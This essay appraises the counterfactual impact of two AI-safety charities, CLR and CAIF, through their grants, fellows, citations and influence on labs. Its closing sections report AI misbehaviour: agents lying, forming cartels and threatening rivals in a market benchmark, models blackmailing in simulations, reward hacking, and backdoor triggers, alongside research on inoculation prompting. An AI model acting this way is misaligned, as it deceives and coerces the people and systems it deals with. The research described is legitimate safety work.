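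So CAIF would probably not exist in anything like its present form without this one funder. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) could not easily replace lost money either. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) describes a sudden shortfall, after which CLR cut its planned 2023 budget by 30% and staff took voluntary pay cuts. This suggests that few other donors were ready to fund research on AI conflict.

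### What the grants paid for

By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) had listed twelve grants, from £10,000 for a project at University College London to $500,000 each for the Carnegie Mellon laboratory and a team at Stanford. By July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) had added five more and said it had yet to list another four. The 17 listed grants total about $3.7 million at rough exchange rates.

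Most of them are for research on cooperation in general. The Stanford team studies how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another. A project in Bonn is about when agents learn to cooperate in large groups without anyone designing them to. The Carnegie Mellon laboratory is closer to CLR's concerns because its aims include avoiding catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems.

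Three of the five newer grants, totaling around $200,000, deal directly with conflict. One funds CLR's own research on spite. Another went to Sophia Hatz, of Uppsala University's Department of Peace and Conflict Research, to measure how good AI systems are at coercion. The third funded a preliminary study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of the risks that interacting AI agents pose to international security. The two Swedish grants may be better value than their size suggests, because people who study war and disarmament had less reason to take up this subject on their own than computer scientists already working on groups of learning agents.

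### Would the research have happened anyway?

Before making a grant, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) asks, among other things, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" It gives priority to improvements that would have been unlikely without its support. This is the right question, but CAIF's lists describe each project and some of the results, not what the grantee would have done without the grant.

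Cooperative AI had a start without CAIF. DeepMind and university researchers wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop on the subject in 2020. The counterfactual value of CAIF's funding therefore depends on what each grant added.

At Oxford, a grant of £166,370 helped Jakob Foerster's new laboratory hire its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. CAIF says only that the grant helped the laboratory "to scale faster", and Foerster would probably have had a laboratory anyway. The case that funding created something new is stronger at Carnegie Mellon, where $3.5 million, a large sum in this field, paid for a laboratory with postdoctoral posts, seminars and visitors. But Conitzer was already interested in the subject. He and Caspar Oesterheld presented a paper on safe Pareto improvements in May 2021, before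 the funder committed the $3 million that September. CLR says that much of the thinking behind that paper took place at CLR before 2019. If so, CLR's ideas may have done more than the later money to bring Conitzer to the subject.

Many of the other grantees could plausibly have found money elsewhere. CAIF's 2023 filing describes them as leading researchers at some of the world's top academic institutions, including Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley. Such people are likely to use a grant well, but they are also the people other funders most want to support. CLR's small grants fund supported research under Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan in 2021, and CAIF later gave $347,424 to a project he co-leads to measure cooperation between competing AI systems. It is unclear from the grant records whether nobody outside this circle would pay for that work, or whether Wellman, as an established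 researcher, had other options.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF) 2024 grant round is more informative. According to its filing for that year, CAIF made three grants from just over 350 applications. In CAIF's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024), Cecilia Elena Tilli wrote that it had used less than half of the grant budget. A large majority of the proposals were outside CAIF's scope, and every one it funded had needed revisions or came with conditions. At the end of the year, CAIF held £2.7 million in reserve, against a minimum target of about £150,000.

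In 2024 CAIF was short of good proposals, not money, so an extra donation would have bought very little research. This counts against the idea that many researchers were ready to do the work and needed only funding. It also means that three years of funding had not yet produced many such researchers. CAIF's vague description of what it wanted was partly to blame, as Tilli acknowledged. CAIF then named specific research areas, asked for short proposals first and opened a track for early-career researchers. The nine further grants by July 2025 suggest that these changes helped.

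Tilli also noted that several promising applicants never reapplied after CAIF rejected them and encouraged them to try again. Some may have dropped the idea, and others may have found another funder. Asking them would be an easy way to learn how much cooperative AI research goes ahead without CAIF, since they had serious projects and CAIF has their contact details.

### Larger funders arrive

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and its partners offered $10 million for research on the safety of large populations of AI agents, far more than CAIF had ever given alone. CAIF's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) announced grants of up to $1 million each, also supported by Google's charitable arm. The partners expect to choose the winners in autumn 2026. CAIF did not say how much of the $10 million is its own.

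CAIF may have helped bring this about. The call, published as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, cites both Dafoe and colleagues and CAIF's report on multi-agent risks. CAIF also had close ties to Google DeepMind, which employs several of its trustees and advisers. However, DeepMind researchers helped start cooperative AI, so ideas could have passed in either direction. A notice of the same call, the Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), mentions three recent papers that inspired it, the first of which is DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety*.

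Another, simpler explanation is that companies now deploy agents that interact with other companies' agents, which is the call's starting point. Google, Schmidt Sciences and a British government agency would probably have become interested in the problem around now even if CAIF had never existed. CAIF and its funder most plausibly gave the field a head start of about five years, so that a few laboratories, some trained students and a vocabulary were in place before the large funders came. How much that head start mattered depends on whether the new money goes to people CAIF helped to train, which the list of winners should show.

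### Where the fellows went

CLR's main training programme, the Summer Research Fellowship, had fourteen fellows in 2021 and nine in 2022. Three of the 2021 fellows took permanent jobs at CLR. Of the 2022 fellows, Mia Taylor joined CLR, Hjalmar Wijk went to ARC, an AI safety organisation, and David Udell went on to research how AI systems acquire values.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) called the fellowship a "springboard" for junior researchers who then moved to organisations such as ARC, Redwood Research, Rethink Priorities and Longview Philanthropy. It added in a footnote that it had not systematically assessed how far it "made a significant difference" to their careers. This matters because CLR chose people who already wanted to do this kind of work, and some of them would have reached the same employers anyway. Those employers also do not mainly work on AI conflict, so if CLR did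 launch these careers, much of the benefit went to AI safety and related causes in general.

Two former fellows are better evidence, because they stayed with the subject. Lewis Hammond was a CLR fellow in 2021, joined the team that set up CAIF, and is now its research director and the first author of its report on multi-agent risks. Nathaniel Sauerberg, whose recent theorems extend the theory of safe Pareto improvements, was a fellow in 2022. His post in Texas might make him look like an outsider, but because he was a fellow, the theorems are weaker evidence that the idea spread by itself and stronger evidence that the training worked. Hammond was already a doctoral student at Oxford when CLR chose him, and might have found the subject anyway.

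CLR also paid for study and research through its small grants fund. In 2021 the fund gave Oesterheld a scholarship for graduate work in computer science, which looks well spent, since he has co-written much of the later research on surrogate goals and SPIs. Of the ten grants the fund made in 2022, only one was explicitly for work on AI conflict. Others funded work on the ethics of spreading life to other planets and on the tendency of neural networks to prefer simple solutions. In the same year CLR staff had calls or meetings with over 150 possible contributors, and guessed that five to ten of them might become really valuable to its community.

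### CAIF's students

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) started its PhD fellowship in autumn 2024. It chose 16 fellows from 150 applications, of whom eight received the full funding package and eight received other benefits. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reported 14 fellows from 240 applicants for the next cohort. CAIF described this as a 35% rise in applications, but its earlier figure implies a 60% rise.

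It is unclear whether the fellowships caused people to enter the field. Nine of the 14 new fellows say they are already PhD students. The best-placed fellows get up to $40,000 a year towards living costs for up to three years. CAIF calls this "top-up funding", so it presumably expects them to have other income. One of them, Annie Ulichney at Berkeley, names the US National Science Foundation as a funder. None of the fellows says what they would have studied without CAIF, but a short biography wouldn't usually include that.

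Three of the 14 fellows work with supervisors whose research CAIF has funded. Two are with Foerster at Oxford, and one is with Ariel Procaccia and Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard. This could be the start of a field that trains its own successors, or it could be funding that circulates within a small group. The fellows study a broad range of topics, including group deliberation, covert collusion between AI agents and how people form social norms. Only Matīss Apinis, a master's student in Latvia, mentions preventing catastrophic conflicts between AI systems, and says the relevant properties of current systems remain "largely unmeasured".

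CAIF could learn more about the fellowship's effect by following up with the applicants it turned down. Its assessors judged 30% of the first 150 applications to be relevant and of high quality, which is about 45 people for 16 places. If most of the roughly 29 others are writing theses on cooperative AI in a few years, the fellowship will have changed less than its supporters hope. If they have moved to other subjects while the fellows have stayed, that would be the best evidence yet that the funding made a difference.

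CAIF has also supported trainees in programmes run by others. *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (Tilli and Eddington, 2025) describes the work of two who were then staying on in an extension of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. One had developed a way to measure how much power an AI agent has. MATS trains people in AI safety with or without CAIF, so CAIF's contribution was probably to the choice of topic.

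### Contests

Contests reach more people than fellowships, but for less time. Entrants to the Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024 designed agents that had to cooperate in open-ended worlds created by language models, rather like those in a tabletop role-playing game. The contest drew 197 participants and 878 submissions, but only 15 did better than the strongest agent the organisers supplied for comparison.

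CAIF's main aim was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models. The number of submissions does not show whether it did, because people also enter contests for the prize, for practice or for a line on a CV. The previous year's contest, which CAIF ran with Google DeepMind and MIT, had 672 submissions from 117 teams competing for $10,000. Better evidence would be how many of those entrants came back in 2024 or have since published on the subject. CAIF also paid for new scenarios that tested bargaining and commitment in the earlier contest, and other researchers can reuse them.

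### Why happy participants prove little

Both charities rely heavily on surveys. In CAIF's survey of its 2024 summer school, 74% reported more motivation for a career in the field, which is 34 people if all 46 attendees answered. Most attendees had just begun a PhD on a related topic or hoped to begin one soon, so they were already keen. They were also answering their hosts, and nobody asked rejected applicants the same question. Feeling motivated in the days after an enjoyable event is weak evidence that someone will take a job in the field three years later.

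CLR asked a better question after its retreat in October 2022. It asked the 33 participants how good a use of their time the event had been compared with what they would otherwise have been doing, and the average answer was 8.1 times as valuable. One wild enthusiast could not have produced this figure alone, because CLR used the geometric mean, which limits the pull of extreme answers. (Answers of 2, 8 and 32 have a geometric mean of 8 and an ordinary average of 14.)

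Participants' answers, taken literally, imply that a day at the retreat was worth more than eight days of their normal activities, but people probably can't estimate such a ratio. They have to imagine the days they gave up, value them, and compare them with an event they have just enjoyed among people who share their concerns. The question also leaves "valuable" undefined, so one person may have meant new friends and another the prevention of astronomical suffering. Anyone who believed the ratio should want to spend much more time at retreats, yet participants put the likelihood that they would like to attend a similar event the next year at 75.7% on average.

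The ratings are also bunched near the top of the scale. When asked whether they would recommend the fellowship to a friend, CLR's fellows gave an average of 9.9 out of 10 in 2021 and 9.5 in 2022. Such ratings would expose a badly run programme, but they cannot distinguish a programme that changes careers from one that is merely pleasant.

After CAIF's 2024 retreat for senior researchers, a majority of survey respondents said it had started new projects or collaborations. CAIF could check this by asking the 38 participants to name those projects and say whether they had already planned to work together, and then seeing a year or two later which projects had produced anything.

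## Have other researchers taken up the ideas?

Research papers are better evidence than surveys and retreats, because outsiders can check which works they cite. Five works cover most of what the two charities and the people around them have written for other researchers. Dafoe and colleagues set out a broad agenda for cooperative AI in 2020. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, turned the thinking behind surrogate goals into a mathematical theory. A short version of the paper appeared in 2021 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, and a journal later published the full one.

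*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, also from 2021, is about agents that are willing to cooperate but fail to because they favour different cooperative outcomes. Its first author, Julian Stastny, was in CLR's conflict group the following year. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy for research on cooperation between AI systems. The newest of the five is the catalogue of multi-agent risks that Hammond and colleagues wrote for CAIF in 2025.

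### What a citation count contains

The catalogue has the clearest citation count, with 111 by early April 2026 according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. That is about eight a month since it came out, which is a lot for a technical report not published in a journal. The site gives no source for its count, so the figure is approximate.

The citation count is less impressive given that the report has 44 authors, many of them prolific. If each had cited it once, in a separate paper, those citations would make up 40% of the total. Such self-citation need not be vanity, since people who help survey a subject tend to keep writing about it. But the count could be this high with only modest interest from other researchers.

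The same page marks seven of the 111 citations as "influential" without defining the word. The label may come from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, which applies it when its software estimates that the cited work mattered a good deal to the citing one. If so, about one citation in sixteen is more than a mention, though the exact ratio doesn't matter much because software measures influence only crudely.

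Some uptake doesn't appear in citation counts. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised the report for its readers in *multi agent risks ready not!*, and attributed it to the "Cooperative AI Institute". The mistake counts slightly in the report's favour, because someone who gets the name wrong probably has no ties to the charity. But the article opens with an IBM engineer's enthusiasm for AI agents, and cites the report as the authority on what could go wrong with them. Businesses were already excited about agents by then. The report gave the lawyers a convenient account of the risks, but they might have found another without it.

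Who cites the 2020 agenda matters more than how many do. It had a good start. *Cooperative AI* (2020), the programme for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, lists Thore Graepel and Allan Dafoe as presenting the paper on 12 December, three days before the date on the public draft. The workshop also invited papers from others and reviewed them without revealing the authors' names, so the field had somewhere to publish from the beginning.

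*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, a paper at the 2024 meeting of IJCAI, another large AI conference, cites the agenda. One of its three authors is Lewis Hammond, CAIF's research director, and CAIF helped make the work possible. The citation is therefore evidence that CAIF's own people build on the founding paper, rather than that other researchers have taken it up independently.

The catalogue also shares authors with the earlier work. Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson, three of the eight people who wrote the 2020 agenda, co-wrote the 2025 report, as did Oesterheld, Conitzer and Clifton. This is an achievement of a kind. In 2020 DeepMind's researchers and CLR's were publishing separate agendas within a year of each other, and five years later people from both efforts wrote one report together, with conflict as one of its three main headings. But because of this overlap,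 the report isn't an outside judgement of the earlier work.

No evidence has turned up that anyone outside the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has used *Normative Disagreement*, though some use may have been missed. CLR gave the paper in 2022 as its example of having "helped to build up the field of Cooperative AI". The only other work found to cite it is a forum post, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, which uses it to support the claim that capable AI systems might make incompatible demands. That post very likely also comes from CLR, because it covers the same ground as the paper on program games by DiGiovanni and colleagues at CLR, and Clifton had said at the end of 2023 that a post would accompany that paper.

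*Welfare Diplomacy* should be easier to judge because it is a benchmark, and researchers who adopt a benchmark report their models' scores on it. The original paper reported scores for several language models. Clifton described it as work with "external collaborators", so CLR had at least persuaded people outside its staff to help build it. Clifton was writing in the year the paper came out, too early to record other people's results. Later papers reporting scores on the benchmark would be good evidence of uptake even if they never mentioned conflict between AI systems, and the absence of such papers would be fairly good evidence against it.

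### The safe Pareto improvements paper in detail

The paper on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) is the best one to examine closely, because its idea is so specific. A researcher can cite *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* out of politeness, but nobody proves a theorem about SPIs by accident. Seven later works take up the idea at length:

| Work | What it does with the idea | Tie to the original paper |
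|---|---|---|
| DiGiovanni and colleagues | Extension to programs that can read each other's code | All three authors were in CLR's conflict group |
| *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* | Use, in an argument about how such programs could avoid failed bargaining | Very likely CLR |
| *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) | Extension to comparing any two games, or rules for games | Probably the same two authors |
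| Sauerberg and Oesterheld, in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* | Extension to promises that others can check afterwards | Shares an author |
| Sauerberg and Oesterheld, in their later paper | Extension to payments, burnt money and outside bettors | Shares an author |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | Use, in language models | Shares both authors |
| Vojta Kovařík's objections, among CLR's listed outputs for 2021 | Criticism | CLR paid for the research |

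Four of the seven share an author with the original. This count assumes that *Choosing What Game to Play* is the 2025 paper that Sauerberg and Oesterheld credit to Oesterheld and Conitzer, as it seems to be. Two of the other three come from CLR, where much of the thinking behind the original took place, and CLR funded the third, Kovařík's.

These seven are not the only papers that cite the original. A citation index would add others, probably mostly passing mentions, though there could be an independent extension among them. There are probably not many, however. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's list of papers that have studied SPIs since the first one has only three entries: an earlier paper of their own, the one by CLR's researchers, and the follow-up by the original authors. They had an incentive to include any outsider's work they knew of, since a growing literature makes a paper easier to publish.

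The extensions are still serious work. Oesterheld and Conitzer focused on principals who change their delegates' goals. DiGiovanni and colleagues drop that restriction and allow any change to the agents' strategies. Their programs "renegotiate", moving to an outcome that is better for both sides whenever the default programs would end in a wasteful one.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show something odder, that a promise to destroy value can make an improvement possible. In one of their games an outcome pays player 1 four and player 2 nothing. To keep the incentives the same, the improved version has to pay player 1 five and player 2 still nothing, and no combination of moves produces that. The players can reach five each, though, through a pair of moves that neither would risk by default. So they agree to make those moves, and player 2 agrees to burn its five. Player 2 accepts this because it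 ends up no worse off than before, and the deal would collapse without it. (Player 2's payoffs cannot rise, because one of the game's outcomes, worth six to player 1 and two to player 2, is already as good as it can get for both.)

The same paper lets the players sell an outsider a kind of insurance contract on the outcome of their game. SPIs then exist in nearly every game where the players' interests are not directly opposed. In the experiments with randomly generated games, payments between players also made SPIs much more common than the older methods did. These results matter for uptake because the 2021 theory applied to few games, which gave outsiders one reason to ignore it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* appeared at AAAI, which also accepted CLR's paper on commitment games, so referees have at least judged this line of research worth publishing.

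*Choosing What Game to Play* seems the most likely to reach a new audience. It starts with a person who can decide whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or receive $5 each. Which is better for them depends on how they would play Chicken, which may be unknown. The paper then points out that people who design auctions and voting rules have the same problem whenever their rules allow several stable outcomes, and suggests using SPIs to compare the rules. Economists could use this method even if they have no interest in AI.

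### Is it fair to set colleagues aside?

Excluding work by insiders reduced the count from seven to zero. This rule is harsh, and in one way it is biased. Anyone who becomes interested in such a small subject soon talks to the people who work on it, applies for their grants or writes papers with them, and the rule then counts that person as an insider. A field that recruited everyone it reached would therefore always score zero.

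Nathaniel Sauerberg, the former CLR fellow, is the hardest case to judge. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), a notice for a talk Sauerberg gave on SPIs in March, lists a visit to Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon and a doctoral adviser in Texas, Sriram Vishwanath, who has no obvious connection with either charity. Clifton's review of 2023 already called Sauerberg and Oesterheld "CLR-external researchers", in the sense that CLR didn't employ them. Sauerberg could have written a thesis about something else and chose not to, which is some evidence that SPIs are interesting on their merits.

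So the zero means only that, as far as the evidence goes, everyone who has taken up SPIs did so through the originators' own network or money. That is roughly what we would expect if CLR influenced research through the people it trained. If nobody outside was working on the idea, the work would probably not have happened without the originators, which strengthens the case for counterfactual impact. But the lack of outside work also weakens the case for wider influence.

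### The objections to surrogate goals

Criticism is also a form of uptake, and often a better one than praise, because a critic has to understand the proposal. The first criticism came from inside the Center on Long-Term Risk. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, a post on the charity's blog by the person who wrote the original one, points out that the two sides will rarely know exactly how attractive each threat is. A threatener may know better than her target how much she would lose by carrying out a threat. This makes it hard to design a surrogate goal that is exactly as tempting to threaten as the real one.

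Kovařík went further, using an example in which bandits ambush a caravan carrying $10 of profit and each side needs $1 for food. If the caravan gives in, $2 worth of goods gets trampled and they split the rest, which leaves each side with $3 after food. If it resists, the goods are lost and people get hurt, which costs the caravan the equivalent of $2, so it gives in. Under an SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan promises to react as it would to weapons. Nothing gets trampled, so giving in leaves the caravan with $4. Resisting would leave it with $9, because unarmed bandits can't stop it.

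This arrangement runs into trouble once it is common enough for merchants to plan around it. If a fraction *ε* of bandits still carry weapons, a merchant whose caravans always resist expects 9(1 − *ε*) − 2*ε*, and one whose caravans always give in expects 4(1 − *ε*) + 3*ε*. Resisting is better whenever *ε* is below one half. Merchants will therefore send out more stubborn caravans, or stubborn caravans will become more common because they earn more, without anybody deciding to cheat. The bandits then get nothing from going unarmed. That's fine if they give up and take to farming, but Kovařík also considers replacing them with rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters. If the rangers leave, both sides do worse than under the old arrangement.

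An SPI therefore works as claimed only under the extra assumption that, outside the particular dispute, everybody behaves as though SPIs had never been invented. Kovařík concluded that the idea would help in some settings and fail in others, and gave a "wild guess" of 75% that it would turn out to be a restatement of things people already do, such as settling a quarrel with shouting instead of knives.

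Oesterheld replied in the comments that the problem was already known, though the SPI paper had not given it much space, and that it does not arise in some cases. For example, two people could send lawyers to settle a dispute and sign contracts that pay each lawyer according to the results of the modified game. The lawyers would then play to win, even knowing that the stakes were partly pretend. Kovařík added a note saying that the objections were not new to the idea's inventors, and withdrew a claim that AI systems could use SPIs only if people formalised them first.

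The more revealing exchange was with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher from outside CLR. Shah thought the caravan should promise more. It should work out how often it would resist if all bandits were armed, then stick to that rate even when they are not, and bandits should refuse to disarm unless it does. Kovařík agreed that this would answer the objection, but said they disagreed about whether anyone could make such a promise. It refers to a world in which unarmed threats never existed, and that world may be too different from ours to work out the rate. Both thought that very advanced AI systems might manage it, though Kovařík noted that such systems might also invent SPIs for themselves.

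This is the best documented case of somebody outside the group engaging with the idea in detail, but it isn't clear that the exchange changed anything. In 2023 CLR's researchers were studying how to make surrogate goals credible and how to find versions that AI systems wouldn't adopt by default, and Clifton mentions schemes for monitoring computing power as one approach. Both questions had come up in the comments, but they are also the obvious ones to ask, and CLR had been thinking about credibility since Baumann's first post.

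The language-model experiments partly address the objection. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that a model will be less inclined to give in to a threat it knows is harmless, as with the stubborn caravan. Their best method therefore has the model answer the translated threat in a fresh context, where it doesn't know the threat is fake and so can't resist it more for that reason. But this only deals with one decision at a time. A company that knows about the method could still choose a tougher model next year, which was Kovařík's main point.

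To its credit, CLR funded the most thorough critique of one of its favourite ideas and then listed it among the year's achievements. But the critic, Kovařík, did not remain an outsider for long. According to the author list on the Longterm Wiki, he later contributed to CAIF's catalogue, mostly while at the same university as Oesterheld and Conitzer.

### A quiet reception on the forums

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also addressed AI safety researchers directly in its 2022 essays on AGI conflict. CLR admitted that the essays "didn't get much engagement", although outside researchers had sent some positive feedback on the drafts. This is probably true, since a charity seeking donations had no reason to invent it.

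The same review says that Tristan Cook's work on how alien civilisations might spread received "considerable engagement" on LessWrong and the EA Forum that year, so readers there were interested in at least some of CLR's work. They may have found aliens more entertaining than a set of conditions on intent alignment. It would be unfair to hold that against the essays, but it does suggest that most AI safety researchers had little interest in reading about the essays' subject.

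Low engagement is hard to interpret on its own, because comments and votes measure how much people want to argue, and a careful piece that everybody accepts can get very few. That explanation is unlikely here, because the essays asked whether the whole research programme was needed. Readers who agreed with them should have acted on them, and readers who disagreed should have disputed them. Few people outside CLR seem to have been asking the question, though CLR's fund that year gave one of the three writers, Samuel Martin, a six-month grant extension to study whether conflict work duplicates alignment work.

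### Language-model agents and the older literature

By 2025 researchers were testing language models in negotiations and social dilemmas, which are situations where each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. CLR and CAIF had been urging this sort of work for years and may have influenced it, but it may instead have grown out of older research. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error alongside each other, was already a large field. By one count, Google Scholar indexed nearly 10,000 papers on it in 2020, the year *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* appeared. Game theory is older still, and a researcher could use a textbook on it to test whether a chatbot cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, without drawing on CLR's or CAIF's work.

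Even the papers closest to CLR rely heavily on that older work. Oesterheld and colleagues cite Thomas Schelling (1960) and Daniel Ellsberg (1968) on the nature of threats. They cite the 2020 agenda, Clifton's agenda and three other works on the dangers of AI systems with conflicting goals, but only Baumann and the SPI paper on surrogate goals. They write that surrogate goals "are not a well-known idea", so they explain them in the model's prompt. They suspect that language models don't understand surrogate goals well. If they are right, this is a rough sign that people have written little on the subject, since these models learn from much of the internet.

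The theory papers have the same pattern. Sauerberg and Oesterheld trace commitments to burn money back to 1976 and cite work on commitments to pay other players from 2004 onwards, but they report that none of this earlier work used the commitments to achieve SPIs. Economists had the tools for decades without using them this way, which is a decent argument that the originators of SPIs added something of their own and that ordinary game theory would not have produced SPIs any time soon. The argument applies only to SPIs, not to the general study of how AI agents bargain.

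The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has also drawn on other researchers' work. Clifton describes staff trying out GPT-4 and Claude on scenarios from the Machiavelli dataset, a collection of text-based games built to test whether AI agents behave ethically. In 2022, CLR had said it was developing "the first Cooperative AI dataset" for language models, but a group of its size was unlikely to stay ahead for long once larger laboratories took an interest in how models behave.

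The papers by Oesterheld's group can't show whether other researchers have taken up the ideas, because the group came up with them. A fairly simple way to find out is to look at the games other researchers choose. A prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome. The meeting-time example has two good outcomes and each side prefers a different one, which can lead to the kind of failure that Stastny's paper, *Normative Disagreement*, describes. If a paper used games with rival cooperative outcomes and gave Stastny's paper as the reason, that would be evidence of influence. A paper that tests language models in a prisoner's dilemma and cites Dafoe and colleagues in its opening paragraph would probably have existed anyway.

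## Have AI companies changed what they train, test or study?

Researchers can take up an idea about threats between AI systems by citing it, but the idea protects nobody until the companies that build those systems act on it. Changes in what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train, test or study would show up in several kinds of document they publish. A model specification or constitution describes how a company wants its models to behave. A safety framework describes which dangerous abilities would make the company add safeguards. A system card lists the tests the company ran on a new model. All three companies also publish research, including some on how they train their models.

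### Looking for bargaining and threats

If a company had adopted safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), the change should be easy to recognise. A specification could tell a model to answer a surrogate threat exactly as it would an ordinary one. A system card could report how often a model makes commitments that rule out SPIs later, which CLR has started to measure itself. No such passage has turned up for any of the three companies. This is weaker evidence for specifications and safety frameworks, which are long and were not read in full. A company might also use the idea under another name, or in training that it doesn't describe.

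In their update on the first half of 2026, staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk did not report that any company had adopted a proposal. This is better evidence because they had good reason to announce a success.

William Anderson, a research strategist at CAIF, reported in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that system cards contain almost no tests of several agents together. The two exceptions Anderson found were Vending Bench Arena, in which AI agents run competing businesses, and a set of basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

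Vending Bench Arena seems to have contributed to a change in how Anthropic trains Claude, partly because it showed the model threatening competitors. According to Anderson, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in the benchmark's simulated market after Anthropic had trained it to resist adversarial agents. Anthropic blamed that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Claude Opus 4.8. People who worry about AI conflict would want this change, but the bad test result is enough to explain it, and Anderson does not credit CAIF or CLR with it.

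Anthropic also tests whether its models will threaten people. It found frontier models blackmailing people in simulated workplaces, and has since reported substantial progress on those scenarios, partly in system cards. These tests measure whether a model will make a threat, whereas a surrogate goal changes what happens when a model receives one. A company could stop its models from blackmailing anyone and still have no policy for when a rival's agent tries to extort one of them.

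### How bad examples spoil a model

CLR has a better claim to have influenced companies on emergent misalignment, a surprising side effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models also became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. For instance, they became more likely to express anti-human views. CLR collaborated on the paper, though Betley works at a different organisation, Truthful AI.

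The Center on Long-Term Risk also lists two later contributions of its own. One paper showed that training on examples of reward hacking, which means satisfying a test without doing the task properly, can cause the same spread of bad behaviour. A case study showed that this spread can happen even when the training examples contain nothing wrong.

Emergent misalignment, unlike SPIs, has drawn researchers from well outside CLR's circle. CLR mentions follow-up work by OpenAI, Anthropic and many others. Academic work continues too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) investigated why some questions draw much worse answers than others after fine-tuning. It found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps to predict how badly it will answer afterwards. It is hard to say how much credit CLR deserves for this interest, since it was one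 collaborator on the paper that started the subject.

CLR's role in the proposed remedy is much larger. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) has seven authors, six of whom list CLR as an affiliation. Their method adds a short instruction to every training example, asking for the behaviour they do *not* want the model to learn, and removes it when the model is used.

In their simplest experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and it learned to do both. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the resulting model almost never spoke Spanish in ordinary use but still often wrote in capitals.

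Tan and colleagues favour the explanation that training changes a model most where the examples are unexpected. On this account, the instruction leads the model to expect Spanish answers, so training on them does little to change its general habits. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model learns to use them. To test this, they taught a small model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

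The same approach worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and harmless statements of unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made the model more malicious in general. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this effect in each case, while the model kept the narrow habit it had been taught. A longer prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a "placebo" prompt with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not.

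They also tried the method on a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code that contained the trigger with 6,000 examples of secure code that did not. A prompt describing a model that turns evil when it sees "an unusual token" largely stopped the trigger from working, even though the prompt did not name the token. So a developer could use the method on a poisoned dataset without first identifying the trigger.

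### The other team with the same idea

Another team published the same technique under the same name in the same month (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025, *Inoculation Prompting*). The team included two Anthropic employees, two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and researchers from MATS, Constellation and Redwood Research. One forum post, *Inoculation prompting*, covered both papers.

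Wichers and colleagues first studied models that cheat at programming. In one training example, the task is to write a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number, the only test uses the number 10, and the solution always returns 2. The researchers added an instruction before problems like this to write code that passes the given test and fails on most other inputs. Models trained this way cheated less and wrote more correct programs when the instruction was removed. With two of the four instructions tested, a model trained entirely on cheating solutions solved more problems than it had before training.

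They found similar benefits in three other settings: flattery about maths answers, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and rude replies on Reddit. They also found that the prompts that best provoke the bad behaviour before training tend to be the best at preventing it, which gives a rule for choosing a prompt. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, leaving aside one setup where no prompt provoked any cheating. But small changes in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

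These dates mostly settle what CLR meant when it credited "concurrent and follow-up work by Anthropic". The concurrent work is the paper by Wichers and colleagues, which covers reward hacking. The follow-up must be the later finding that the method also prevents the wider misalignment that reward hacking causes. That finding came after both CLR's paper and the one by Wichers and colleagues. They had already written that future work would try the method in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for what it does, so Anthropic didn't need CLR's paper to take the next step.

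The LessWrong post *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* says that Anthropic uses the technique in production, though it does not suppress reward hacking completely. This is weak evidence by itself, because it is a second-hand remark in an argument for more research. If true, it is the best example so far of a company training its models with a method that CLR staff helped to develop.

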